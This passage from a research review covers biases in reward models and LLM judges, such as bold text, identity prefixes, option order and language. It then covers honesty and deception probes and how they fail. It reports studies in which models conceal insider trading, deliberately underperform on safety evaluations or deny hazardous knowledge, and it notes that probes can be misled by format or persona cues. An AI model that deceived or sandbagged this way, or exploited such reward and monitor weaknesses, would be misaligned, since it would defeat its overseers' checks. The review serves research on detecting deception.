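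It is unclear whether any of this matters for responses of normal length. As a first step towards finding out, Christian and colleagues (2025) scored about 7,500 short phrases from a website where volunteers choose which of two things they rank higher. "Unconditional love" came first for five of the ten reward models, so the higher scores for emotional words extend at least to phrases. The reward models and the volunteers put a random pair of items in the same order about 65 per cent of the time, while two reward models agreed with each other about 78 per cent of the time. The volunteers' favourite, "Universe", had an average rank of 320 among the models. However, the volunteers were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures.

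They also ran an automated search for high-scoring sequences of several tokens, mostly on GRM-Gemma2-2B. This model gave "LOVE" a score of 4.56, and putting the word between double asterisks nearly doubled the score to 9.05. Longer searches produced ungrammatical strings about authentic love and subjective bliss. Because these searches look for extremes, they provide little evidence about typical responses. Neither study includes a direct test, which would compare two equally good full-length answers, one praising independence and the other friendship.

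### Statements of identity

A few words at the start of a response can also shift its score. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on Reddit threads, using upvotes as preference labels, then put short statements such as "I am a woman." in front of the responses. Unlike most reward models, theirs took both responses in a single input, and they scored each pair in both orders so that order could not affect the result.

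One test gave a reward model pairs of responses that were identical except for the prefix. The model, built on Llama 2 7B and trained on data from a legal-advice forum, preferred the response beginning "I am a woman." to the one with no prefix in 98.8 per cent of cases, and to the one beginning "I am a man." in 90.5 per cent. Another test used pairs of different responses, each with its own prefix. Without prefixes, the model agreed with the Reddit votes 79 per cent of the time. The table shows how prefixes changed that figure.

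| Prefix on the better response | Prefix on the worse response | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | "I am a woman." | −18.0 |
| "I am a man." | "I am a woman." | −9.2 |
| None | "I am a man." | −3.7 |
| "I am a man." | None | +1.6 |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | +5.8 |
| "I am a woman." | None | +9.0 |

As with bold text, even a small addition to the score can produce a win rate of almost 99 per cent between otherwise identical responses. The accuracy figures show that the addition is large enough to overturn nearly one correct ranking in four.

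Part of the effect may have little to do with gender. On the Reddit data, responses with any statement of identity beat those without one. On an Anthropic dataset of machine-written responses, having no prefix did best. People asking for or giving advice on a forum often introduce themselves, whereas an AI assistant that says "I am a man" sounds odd. The reward models may have partly been scoring how well the opening suited the kind of text they were trained on. That would not explain why "woman" beat "man" on every Reddit forum tested, or why "I am black." tended to beat "I am white."

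Kumar and colleagues trace the bias mainly to the preference data. They also prompted base models to choose between the prefixed responses before any preference training, and each model tested had its own pattern. Flan-T5-Large, for example, strongly preferred "white" to "hispanic", and Falcon-7B the reverse. After training on the same data, the reward models converged on similar preferences. This result is compatible with the findings on "love" and "freedom" if the base model matters most where the preference data contain few relevant examples. Forum comments contain many first-person openings for a reward model to learn from, but few opinions on what the greatest thing ever is. The study of "love" and "freedom" also found that training brought different base models closer together.

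As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues added three copies of every training pair with randomly chosen prefixes and an unchanged label, so that prefixes no longer predicted the label. The retrained model was much harder to mislead and about as accurate as before. It had almost no preference between "woman" and "man", though it now favoured responses with no prefix. Training with race prefixes also reduced the influence of gender prefixes, but by less.

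### The styles of particular language models

Reward models may also favour text that reads like the work of a particular language model. Fein and colleagues measured this with the five reward models from their length tests. For each response y to a prompt x, they computed how predictable the text was to a language model m, per byte:

s_m = log P_m(y|x) / bytes(y).

Some text is predictable to every model, so the researchers subtracted the median of the same quantity across the other language models in a panel of ten. A high difference means the response is unusually natural for model m compared with the others. The researchers then correlated this difference with the reward for 4,800 responses written by 24 models.

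| Reward model | Average correlation, ignoring sign | Correlation for its own base model | Correlation for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.08 | +0.11 | +0.27 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.11 | +0.19 | +0.25 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.09 | +0.06 | +0.24 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.12 | −0.05 | +0.37 |
| DeBERTa | 0.10 | not in the panel | +0.18 |

The average correlation of about 0.1 corresponds to roughly 1 per cent of the variance in reward ranks. Correlations for individual language models are larger, between 0.2 and 0.4 in either direction, or 4 to 16 per cent of the variance. Fein and colleagues conclude that style contaminates the rewards and warn that a policy could earn inflated scores for sounding like a favoured model.

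The figures don't show that reward models prefer responses typical of related language models. All five reward models, including the old DeBERTa one, had their highest correlation with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had a slightly negative correlation with its own base model. Shared training data could explain why such different reward models agree, but responses that are likely under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may also be better. The calculation also pools responses to different prompts, which can create a correlation by itself, as it can with length. Subtracting the panel median removes general predictability but doesn't rule out any of these explanations.

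A comparison in *RewardBench 2* (2025) is a better test of favouritism because it examines how different reward models rank the same responses, which holds quality constant. Reward models ranked responses from their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. This preference remained when the analysis separated reward models by training data. The data also had an influence, since reward models trained on preference data from the Tulu project more strongly preferred responses by Tulu models. LLM judges similarly favour their own model family, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that this preference shrank by 61 per cent after adjusting for how predictable each text was to the judge.

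### The order of answer options

A standard reward model scores one response at a time, so it cannot favour whichever of two responses comes first. Order within the prompt can still affect its scores. Fein and colleagues gave their five reward models multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks, moved the correct option through positions A to D, and recorded how often that option scored highest. A model without position bias would be equally accurate at every position.

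The paper gives the standard deviation in accuracy across the four answer positions as 2 to 28 per cent, but the smallest single value is 0.8 points, for Skywork-Llama-8B on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. The largest is 27.7 points, for DeBERTa on mathematics questions. DeBERTa strongly favoured the last option, and the four newer models favoured the first over the last.

In this format the response names a letter ("The answer is B"), so the reward might depend on the letter instead of the position. A second version of the test avoids this problem by listing the options in a sentence and scoring the bare answer, but the bias persisted. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the most accurate of the five on RewardBench 2, accuracy on mathematics questions differed by 24.3 points between lists with the correct answer first and lists with it last. On MMLU the difference was only 1.8 points.

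Order probably matters most when a reward model has little other information for judging an answer. A bare number in reply to a mathematics problem shows no working, so a small preference for the first option can decide the ranking. Reward models rarely score bare multiple-choice answers in ordinary training, but users ask assistants to pick from lists of products, plans or diagnoses. A policy trained on scores with this bias could learn to favour the option the user mentioned first.

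## How far do order and presentation decide preference judgments?

Presentation can also sway the people and language models that supply preference labels. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how much tone sways people. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes with a hidden instruction to sound authoritative or to sound cautious and uncertain. One group of paid crowdworkers rated the responses from 1 to 5, and another marked specific errors, with instructions to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers also checked 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows how many responses each group marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

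| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers (%) | Researchers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2 | 24.6 |

Crowdworkers marked the most errors in the cautious responses, where the researchers found the fewest. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong, which may explain the researchers' figures but not the crowdworkers'. The researchers' percentages are rough. They checked responses to five instructions, so each percentage is probably based on about 60 responses, and they knew the hypothesis. But sampling error alone can't explain the gap between 2.2 and 24.6 per cent.

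An annotator's first impression of a response on one criterion also seems to affect their ratings on others. Hosking and colleagues showed annotators some responses to a different prompt. These were irrelevant but no less factual than other responses, yet annotators marked more factual errors in them. Overall ratings also tracked errors more closely when annotators had first worked through a list of possible errors.

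The evidence on length is weaker because, like the French votes on bold text, it is only correlational. Ratings rose with length until repetition became a problem, but this may be because longer responses were more useful.

People may be less sensitive to order. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. Voters in the sample chose answer A 2,771 times and answer B 2,659 times, so A won 51.0 per cent of the decisive votes. If the letters follow the order on the screen, this result is compatible with no position bias.

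### Swapping the two responses

To measure position bias in an LLM judge, researchers ask for a verdict on the same pair twice and swap the responses in between. Let *f* be the share of pairs in which the judge picks the first response both times, and *l* the share in which it picks the last response both times. If there are no ties, then

flip rate = *f* + *l*, and

P(first response wins) − 0.5 = (*f* − *l*) / 2.

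The flip rate counts every verdict that depends on order, while the second measure, usually called position bias, measures only the imbalance between the two positions. A judge with *f* and *l* both at 10 per cent has no position bias by this definition, but a fifth of its verdicts depend on order.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including the newest models as of April 2026. The table gives the size, but not the direction, of some of these judges' position bias on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers.

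| Judge | Position bias |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 |

The best judges are almost neutral, but newer models are not always less biased. GPT-5.4 has nearly twice the bias of GPT-4o, which is two years older. Norman and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning to make the comparison fair, so judges that reason before answering may behave differently.

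The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the reported figures are inconsistent. By the formulas above, the flip rate must be at least twice the position bias. Llama 3.3 70B has a position bias of 0.057, so its flip rate should be at least 11.4 per cent, but the reported rate is 7.7 per cent. The two measures probably treat ties differently.

Repeating the same question does not reveal position bias, because a judge that always picked the first response would give the same answer every time. Qwen 3 8B had the worst position bias of the 21 judges and also the highest agreement with itself across repeated runs, at 0.992.

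### Close pairs flip most

Verdicts flip more often when the choice is hard. In the same study, the median flip rate was 9 per cent on MT-Bench and 17 per cent on JudgeBench, which contains harder questions with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini flipped 12.7 per cent of the time on MT-Bench and 38.0 per cent on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, perhaps because few of its pairs were hard for them. Both chose the correct answer there about 96 per cent of the time.

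*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) used texts that people had already rated to measure closeness directly, and found that order changed verdicts mostly when the ratings were close. A constant bias towards one position would produce this pattern, because it can overturn only preferences weaker than itself. A flip rate therefore depends on the pairs as well as the judge. It is also a poor guide to how well a judge ranks texts. Across judges, overall consistency correlated with ranking quality at 0.56, which was not statistically significant, while consistency on pairs with a large quality gap correlated at 0.90.

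Bias measured on one task may not carry over to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly biased on MT-Bench, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that the model strongly preferred the second position when comparing news summaries. Of the 908 summary pairs on which its verdict was unstable, it chose whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first in both orders once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was close to neutral on the same data.

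Some tasks produce very high flip rates. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini chose the same position in both orders for 78.7 per cent of pairs in one set of long texts. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared chatbot responses containing advertisements. Their verdicts failed to swap correctly when the order was reversed 31.4 per cent of the time on average, and the best judge's rate was 24.4 per cent. This error rate also counts ties that turned into wins, so it is not directly comparable with a flip rate.

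### Small effects and doubtful ones

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran 50 trials on each of 29 pairs and reports that the first response, "A", won the majority on 21 pairs with GPT-4o-mini as judge (p = 0.024) and on 17 with GPT-4.1-mini (p = 0.458). The difference between the two judges is within chance. Even the GPT-4o-mini result is hard to interpret, because the paper describes randomising the order in every trial. A judge that followed the content would then pick the first position about half the time, but on the median question only 4 to 6 per cent of trials went against the majority. Such stable verdicts make more sense if "A" labels a particular response rather than a position, in which case some of its 21 wins may reflect quality.

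In the repeated trials, an average of 13.6 per cent of verdicts went against the judge's own majority. Some of the flips in a swap test at the same settings would therefore happen without any swap, and only repeated runs in each order can separate this noise from the effect of order.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, found small effects when GPT-5.2 ranked five responses at a time in random order. If order had no effect, each position would win about 20 per cent of the time, and the actual rates ranged from 17.9 to 22.4 per cent. The longer response ranked higher in 53.7 per cent of about 149,000 pairs implied by the rankings. The responses came from models of different quality, so this figure does not isolate the effect of length, but a strong preference for long text is unlikely unless something else offset it.

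Norman and colleagues report an even smaller length effect. The correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011 for all 21 judges and below 0.005 for most. These values are suspiciously small, because chance alone would typically produce correlations of around 0.02 in 2,391 pairs. Combining the two orders may have cancelled a real correlation if the calculation did not reverse the length difference along with the verdict. The GPT-5.2 result is better evidence that length bias in recent judges is mild, at least without controls for quality.

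### What swapping and order terms assume

The simplest remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and keep only the pairs where the same response wins both times. This doubles the number of judgments and mostly removes pairs that are close in quality, so a comparison between two similar models loses much of its data. Swapping also cancels only the effects of position, not those of length, bold text or confident tone, which stay with a response in either order.

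Another option is to average the two verdicts. Cai and colleagues show why this distorts the results. They add an order term to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds(A preferred to B) = s(A) − s(B) + *a* · *b*,

where s is the judge's underlying score, *a* is +1 when A comes first and −1 when it comes second, and *b* is the judge's order effect. A positive *b* favours the first position.

Suppose A's score is 1 higher than B's and *b* is 2. A then wins 95 per cent of the time when it comes first and 27 per cent when it comes second. Without the order effect, A would win 73 per cent of the time. Averaging the two orders gives 61 per cent, so it still identifies the right winner but understates the margin.

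It also makes the margins inconsistent. If A's score is 1 higher than B's and B's is 1 higher than C's, the averages correspond to log-odds of 0.45 for A against B, 0.45 for B against C, and 1.05 for A against C. In a Bradley-Terry model the first two would have to add up to the third, but they add up to only 0.90, so no set of scores can fit the averages exactly. Cai and colleagues avoid this by estimating *b* for each judge and removing it before they compare scores.

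This method does not always need each pair to be shown in both orders. Suppose a judge sees A before B, B before C, and A before C. Adding the log-odds for the first two comparisons and subtracting the third cancels the scores and leaves *b*. But if there are only two systems and one always comes first, no calculation can separate the effect of its quality from the effect of its position.

The order term assumes that the order effect is the same for every pair. Cai and colleagues tested this assumption in simulations by letting the effect vary from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 1. Agreement with the true ranking, measured by Kendall's τ (1 is perfect), fell from about 0.97 to 0.93. A ranking from the limited human comparisons alone reached 0.89. They also tested real judgments on three benchmarks, using the five judges most sensitive to order and keeping only 5 per cent of the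 swapped comparisons. A model that ignored order became much worse at predicting human votes, while the one with the order term remained stable.

The method also assumes that it can safely leave out ties, which made up about 7 per cent of the judges' verdicts on Chatbot Arena, but a judge might declare ties more often in one order than in the other. It further assumes that the human voters have no position bias. The human part of the model has no order term, so any such bias would count as human preference.

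### The order of a grading scale

Even when a judge scores one response at a time, its instructions list the possible scores in some order. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight judges a five-point scale with a description of each score. They rotated the list through ten orders so that every score appeared equally often in every position. An unbiased judge would then choose the score in each position 20 per cent of the time. The table gives the results for three of the judges on news summaries.

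| Judge | Chose first option in list (%) | Chose last option in list (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8 | 16.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3 | 21.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5 | 31.4 |

The bias runs in opposite directions in GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-27B, so no fixed order of options would suit both. When a model scored several criteria in one prompt, such as coherence and fluency, moving a criterion within the list also changed its average score, by up to 0.80 points out of five.

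Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options made almost no difference. Adding worked reference points for both ends of the scale reduced the spread of the position effects by about a third. Averaging over several orders worked better. Using three orders gave 70 per cent of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten orders gave, while repeating one order ten times gave 8 per cent. Random orders did about as well as carefully balanced ones. The improvement was clear mainly for strongly biased judges, because a judge without position bias can still disagree with people for other reasons.

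Xu and colleagues also found that averaging over orders changed which of four candidate responses scored highest, and therefore which one best-of-N sampling would return, on 15 to 41 per cent of prompts. Position bias probably does not explain all of these changes, since the nearly unbiased GPT-OSS-120B had rates of 21 to 38 per cent. Averaging may simply break ties, because a single order gives whole-number scores and several candidates can share first place.

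### Familiar text and familiar languages

LLM judges may also favour text that they can easily predict. This is usually measured by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, which is low for familiar text. *Who Judges Matters* found that predictability accounted for much of judges' preference for their own model family. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked whether predictability also explains why judges favour some languages.

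They had seven judges choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to a multiple-choice question, with one answer in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. The prompt told the judges to disregard language. If a judge is more accurate when the English answer is correct than when the other answer is correct, it favours English:

English preference = accuracy(English answer correct) − accuracy(other answer correct).

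This comparison controls for quality better than most, because each question has a known answer and professional translators produced the other versions. Most judges favoured English when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, judges differed. Aya-Expanse-32B still favoured English almost everywhere, while M-Prometheus-14B, which was trained for many languages, nearly always favoured the language of the question.

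Perplexity explained only part of this. For M-Prometheus-14B, the correlation between an answer's relative perplexity and the judge's preference for it was about −0.3 to −0.4, or 9 to 16 per cent of the variance. Adding language to the regression explained more, especially for Yoruba. However, Zhou and colleagues measured perplexity after GPT-4.1 had rewritten the answers in the judge's style, which they acknowledge adds noise. With a noisy measure, some of the effect of perplexity would appear as an effect of language, so language may matter less than the regression suggests.

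Pooling judgments across languages can also cause problems. After removing position effects, Cai and colleagues tested whether their 21 judges' shared ranking of chatbots matched human votes on non-English prompts. The test failed in every usable split of the data, but it no longer failed when they estimated the shared ranking from non-English prompts alone. The judges' rankings therefore seem to have varied with language in roughly the same way as people's, and a single ranking dominated by English prompts hid this.

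### Questions about a model's own preferences

Researchers also ask language models which outcomes they themselves prefer, and order affects these answers too. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes. They put each question in both orders, sampled several answers and pooled them into one probability per pair. They then fitted a model in which the value of an outcome x varies randomly around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x):

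P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. More capable models fitted this formula better and had fewer cycles in their preferences, which the researchers took as evidence of coherent values.

Pooling the two orders makes a pure order effect look like indifference. A model that always picks the first option will choose each option in a pair 50 per cent of the time, just like one that picks at random. Mazeika and colleagues defend pooling by suggesting that a model forced to choose may express indifference by always picking the same position.

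Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, treat sensitivity to format as a finding instead of averaging over it. They tested models for cultural values and found that irrelevant changes in presentation could shift the answers considerably. They also revisited a comparison from *Utility Engineering* between the lives of people in different countries. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o mostly chose it.

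The two sets of results are compatible. In the earlier example with a score difference of 1 and an order effect of 2, reversing the order always changes the more likely answer, but the pooled answers rank A above B and B above C. Pooling can therefore recover a consistent ranking even when a model's individual answers do not reliably match it. Such a ranking may predict the model's average behaviour over many random orders, but it does little to predict the model's answer when a user lists the options in one particular order.

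Pooling over order also can't correct for wording or for a missing neutral option, since both stay the same when the options swap places. A forced choice can be stable even when a model rates the two options almost equally. Yagubyan's two judges usually picked the same winner each time, although their separate scores for the two responses differed by an average of only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other on a ten-point scale.

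## What do honesty probes track besides honesty?

An honesty probe can pick up any feature that separates the honest examples in its training data from the dishonest ones. Candidates include how likely the text is, whether it follows an instruction and which character the model is playing.

### Truth without labels

Early probes aimed at truth rather than lies. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to recover what a model knows without using labels, because people cannot label answers that they are unable to check. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), pairs each yes-no question with the answer "Yes" and then with the answer "No", and collects the model's activations for both versions. It subtracts each group's average, which removes much of the trace left by the words "Yes" and "No" themselves. It then trains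 a probe p to minimise this quantity, averaged over all questions:

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + (min{p(yes), p(no)})².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to every statement.

Averaged over five language models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. CCS also seemed to separate a model's knowledge from its output. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while that of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. The misleading examples had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence for this separation comes from one model.

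CCS depends on the idea that few features besides truth are consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-no property of the questions can be used to construct a probe that is just as consistent. For example, let h be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest, and set p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. The first term is then (h − h)² = 0. Since either h or 1 − h is always 0, the second term is also 0. A probe for even letter counts would therefore have a perfect loss.

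The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews with either "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. The CCS probes' accuracy at telling whether the reviews were positive fell to 50 per cent, which is chance, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly instead. In another version, the prompt included the opinion of Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and the probes learned Alice's opinion. Simpler clustering methods, which have no consistency term, failed in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that all these methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations.

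### Truth and likelihood

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that one set of probes trained with labels failed on statements containing the word "not", as Marks and Tegmark (2023) recount in *The Geometry of Truth*. A probe trained only on positive statements may learn that "Paris" and "France" belong together instead of learning whether a statement is true. It will then also classify "The city of Paris is not in France" as true.

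Likelihood is a more general version of this problem. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between the truth of a statement and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave it. The correlation was 0.85 for statements about which country a city is in and 0.95 for Spanish translations. For the negated versions, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89, because the model still gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in".

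"The Geometry of Truth" tested whether truth probes only track likelihood by training some probes on text with no factual content, whose last token was either the most likely continuation or the 100th most likely. These probes did well on statements about Spanish translations but worse than chance on datasets where likely statements tend to be false. Probes trained on true and false statements together with their opposites transferred better to new kinds of statement. The activations therefore contain information about truth beyond likelihood, at least for the simple facts in these tests.

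Editing activations separated truth from likelihood less cleanly. Marks and Tegmark added a probe's direction to the activations for false statements and measured how far this moved the model towards calling them true. A score of 1 means that the model became as confident in the false statements as it was in true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, a direction from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85, while a direction from the likelihood text still scored 0.70. The likelihood direction may have worked so well because the test used Spanish translations, where truth and likelihood almost coincide.

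Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that, using simple, uncontroversial facts, they cannot distinguish what is true from what people commonly believe, a distinction Levinstein and Herrmann had raised.

### From truth to deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using simple material, such as facts that follow an instruction to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. They report AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses, their probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses, but they still did not consider this good enough for a robust defence.

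The 1 per cent applies only to chat that has nothing to do with deception. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two of the same probes on harmless responses that resemble lies. These included sarcasm, answers from a game that allows only wrong answers, and an actor rehearsing a line such as "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." The probes flagged 87 to 100 per cent of the responses in these groups as deceptive. They flagged fewer than 36 per cent when the model translated or paraphrased someone else's lie, or spoke as a visiting alien.

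The lower rates may have causes other than the honesty of these responses. Gupta and colleagues averaged each probe's score over the whole response. Their sample translation and paraphrase both end with a sentence explaining what the model has done, which would dilute the score. In their sample alien response, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so there is no falsehood to detect.

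The two probes disagreed most when the model spoke as a medieval peasant. The probe trained on role-play scenarios flagged 96 per cent of these responses, while the probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions flagged 4 per cent. Both probes came from the same research group and used the same language model, so the difference must come largely from the training data.

### Instructed lies and other lies

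Transfer from one kind of lie to another is similarly uneven. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared lies that Llama 3.1 70B told on instruction with lies it told because the scenario gave it an incentive. The two kinds share part of their representation. The cosine between their directions was 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, where 1 means the same direction and chance would give about 0.01.

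Probes trained on spontaneous lies transferred almost perfectly to instructed ones, with an AUROC of 0.999. Probes trained on instructed lies reached at best 0.918 on spontaneous ones, compared with 0.981 for probes trained and tested on spontaneous lies. When probes also had to classify the type of deception, those trained on instructed lies identified only 16 per cent of spontaneous fabrications. The asymmetry may come from the labels. Instructed lies were labelled according to the instruction, so a probe could lower its loss by detecting the instruction to lie. This would not work for spontaneous lies, because an LLM judge labelled them by assessing the response.

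Some probes even score unfamiliar lies as more honest than honest answers. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on cases where a model denies having hazardous knowledge that it does have. A standard linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.14, while a probe trained on examples from the same dataset reached about 0.95. The second probe used activations from a follow-up question, so the comparison is not exact, but it shows that information separating the lies from honest answers was available. The first probe may have scored the denials as honest because they look much like ordinary refusals.

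Removing unwanted parts of a probe can help it detect deception outside its training data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) broke the activations behind a role-play probe into components and used an LLM's descriptions of the components to choose which to keep. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports that concealed insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on deliberate underperformance. Both results come from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

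### Two answers under one persona

In the most systematic test so far, von Klinski and colleagues had three language models answer questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters whose beliefs contradict established facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The persona prompts described the character without telling the model how to answer. An LLM judge and a human reviewer kept only the questions that all three models answered correctly as an assistant and incorrectly in character, which left 1,486 questions and 8,916 responses.

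Every false response in this dataset follows a persona prompt, and every true one follows "You are a helpful assistant." A probe that detected only persona prompts would therefore have a perfect AUROC. To address this, the researchers made a second version in which both responses follow the persona prompt. For instance, the conspiracy-theorist prompt precedes both the claim that the government faked the Moon landing and the statement that the landing was real. A probe that detected only persona prompts would have an AUROC of 0.5 on this version.

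They also built three tests in which truth runs against one other feature.

- In the likelihood test, the model sees a quiz that awards points for false answers, with mostly false answers so far. The next false answer is then more likely than the true one in every pair.
- In the persona-belief test, the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as Nora, who thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. It adds that the answer may agree or disagree with her.
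- In the compliance test, the prompt demands a format that only the wrong answer follows. If it asks for square brackets, the correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as (13) and the wrong one as [11]. Other prompts demand round brackets, so the shape of the bracket does not reveal the label.

The table gives the AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones with Llama 3.3 70B. Most of the probes are named after the researchers whose training method they reproduce. RepE stands for representation engineering, the source of the honest and dishonest instructions.

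| Probe | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under persona prompt | Compliance test | Likelihood test | Persona-belief test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cundy | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 | 0.639 | 1.000 |
| Marks/Bürger Lie | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 1.000 | 0.791 |
| Zou RepE | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 | 0.588 | 1.000 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 | 0.720 | 0.640 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Self-Description | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 | 0.643 | 0.000 |
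| Marks/Bürger Truth | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 | 0.982 | 0.621 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 | 0.399 | 0.747 |
| Cooney | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| MacDiarmid | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 | 0.791 | 1.000 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most earlier probes score well when each answer keeps its own prompt. When the answers share a prompt, the Goldowsky-Dill RepE probe falls from 0.862 to 0.438 and the Cooney probe from 0.901 to 0.328. Removing the prompt as a cue can only lower a score to 0.5, or chance, so something else must be pushing the Cooney probe's ranking the wrong way. The shared prompt also makes true answers unlikely and out of character, reversing the usual pattern in which true answers are more likely and more compliant.

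A control experiment makes it unlikely that the probes were confused merely because the true response, under the shared persona prompt, is text the model would not have produced itself. With both responses under the ordinary assistant prompt, the false response is the unnatural one, yet seven of the nine earlier probes did better than under the persona prompt. The score of Cooney's probe rose to 0.991.

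All but one of the earlier probes score below chance on compliance, meaning they tend to rate a wrong answer in the right brackets as more honest than a right answer in the wrong brackets. The exception, Goldowsky-Dill Self-Description, contrasts the answers "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" Its developers reversed its direction because that worked better in their tests. It also scores 0.196 on the original persona data and 0.000 on persona belief, so its 0.956 on compliance looks like another sign that the probe is inverted rather than evidence that it is robust.

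Format compliance alone does not explain the persona results. The Cundy probe has the lowest compliance score, 0.032, and the highest score of any earlier probe under the shared prompt, 0.901. Its training data pair truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt, so it could not learn to use the prompt as a cue.

### Training on questions that demand the false answer

The new probe of von Klinski and colleagues is also linear and differs mainly in its training data. Part of the data consists of true and false statements, with negated versions, given in response to a user's request for a fact, so a true statement is also the compliant one. To separate truth from compliance, the researchers added questions such as "Does Oxygen have the symbol O?" after an instruction to answer "No" to every question. They supplied both answers and labelled "Yes" as honest and "No" as a lie. The model assigned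 the false answer more than 99 per cent of the probability, so the honest answer was unlikely as well as non-compliant.

This probe scored 0.976 under the shared persona prompt, the best result on Llama. Its perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are less impressive because the training data contrasted truth with exactly those features. The persona results are better evidence, since no personas appeared in training. However, the responses still differ in wording, which a text-only classifier might exploit.

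Part of the improvement came from changing which token the probe reads. The Marks/Bürger Truth probe uses activations from the last token of a statement. Using the marker that ends the model's turn instead raised its score under the shared prompt from 0.607 to 0.898, without the new questions that demand a false answer. Adding those questions accounts for most of the remaining gain on Llama. They seem to matter far more on Gemma 4 31B, where the Marks/Bürger Lie probe, which has nearly the same training data without them, scored 0.215 and the new probe scored 0.988.

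On Gemma 3 27B, the new probe averaged 0.900 under the shared prompt, slightly below the Cundy probe's 0.934. The new probe scored lowest, at 0.693, on a wizard from the *Harry Potter* books. Fictional characters were the hardest on all three models. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that facts about well-described fictional worlds may be entangled with facts about the real one.

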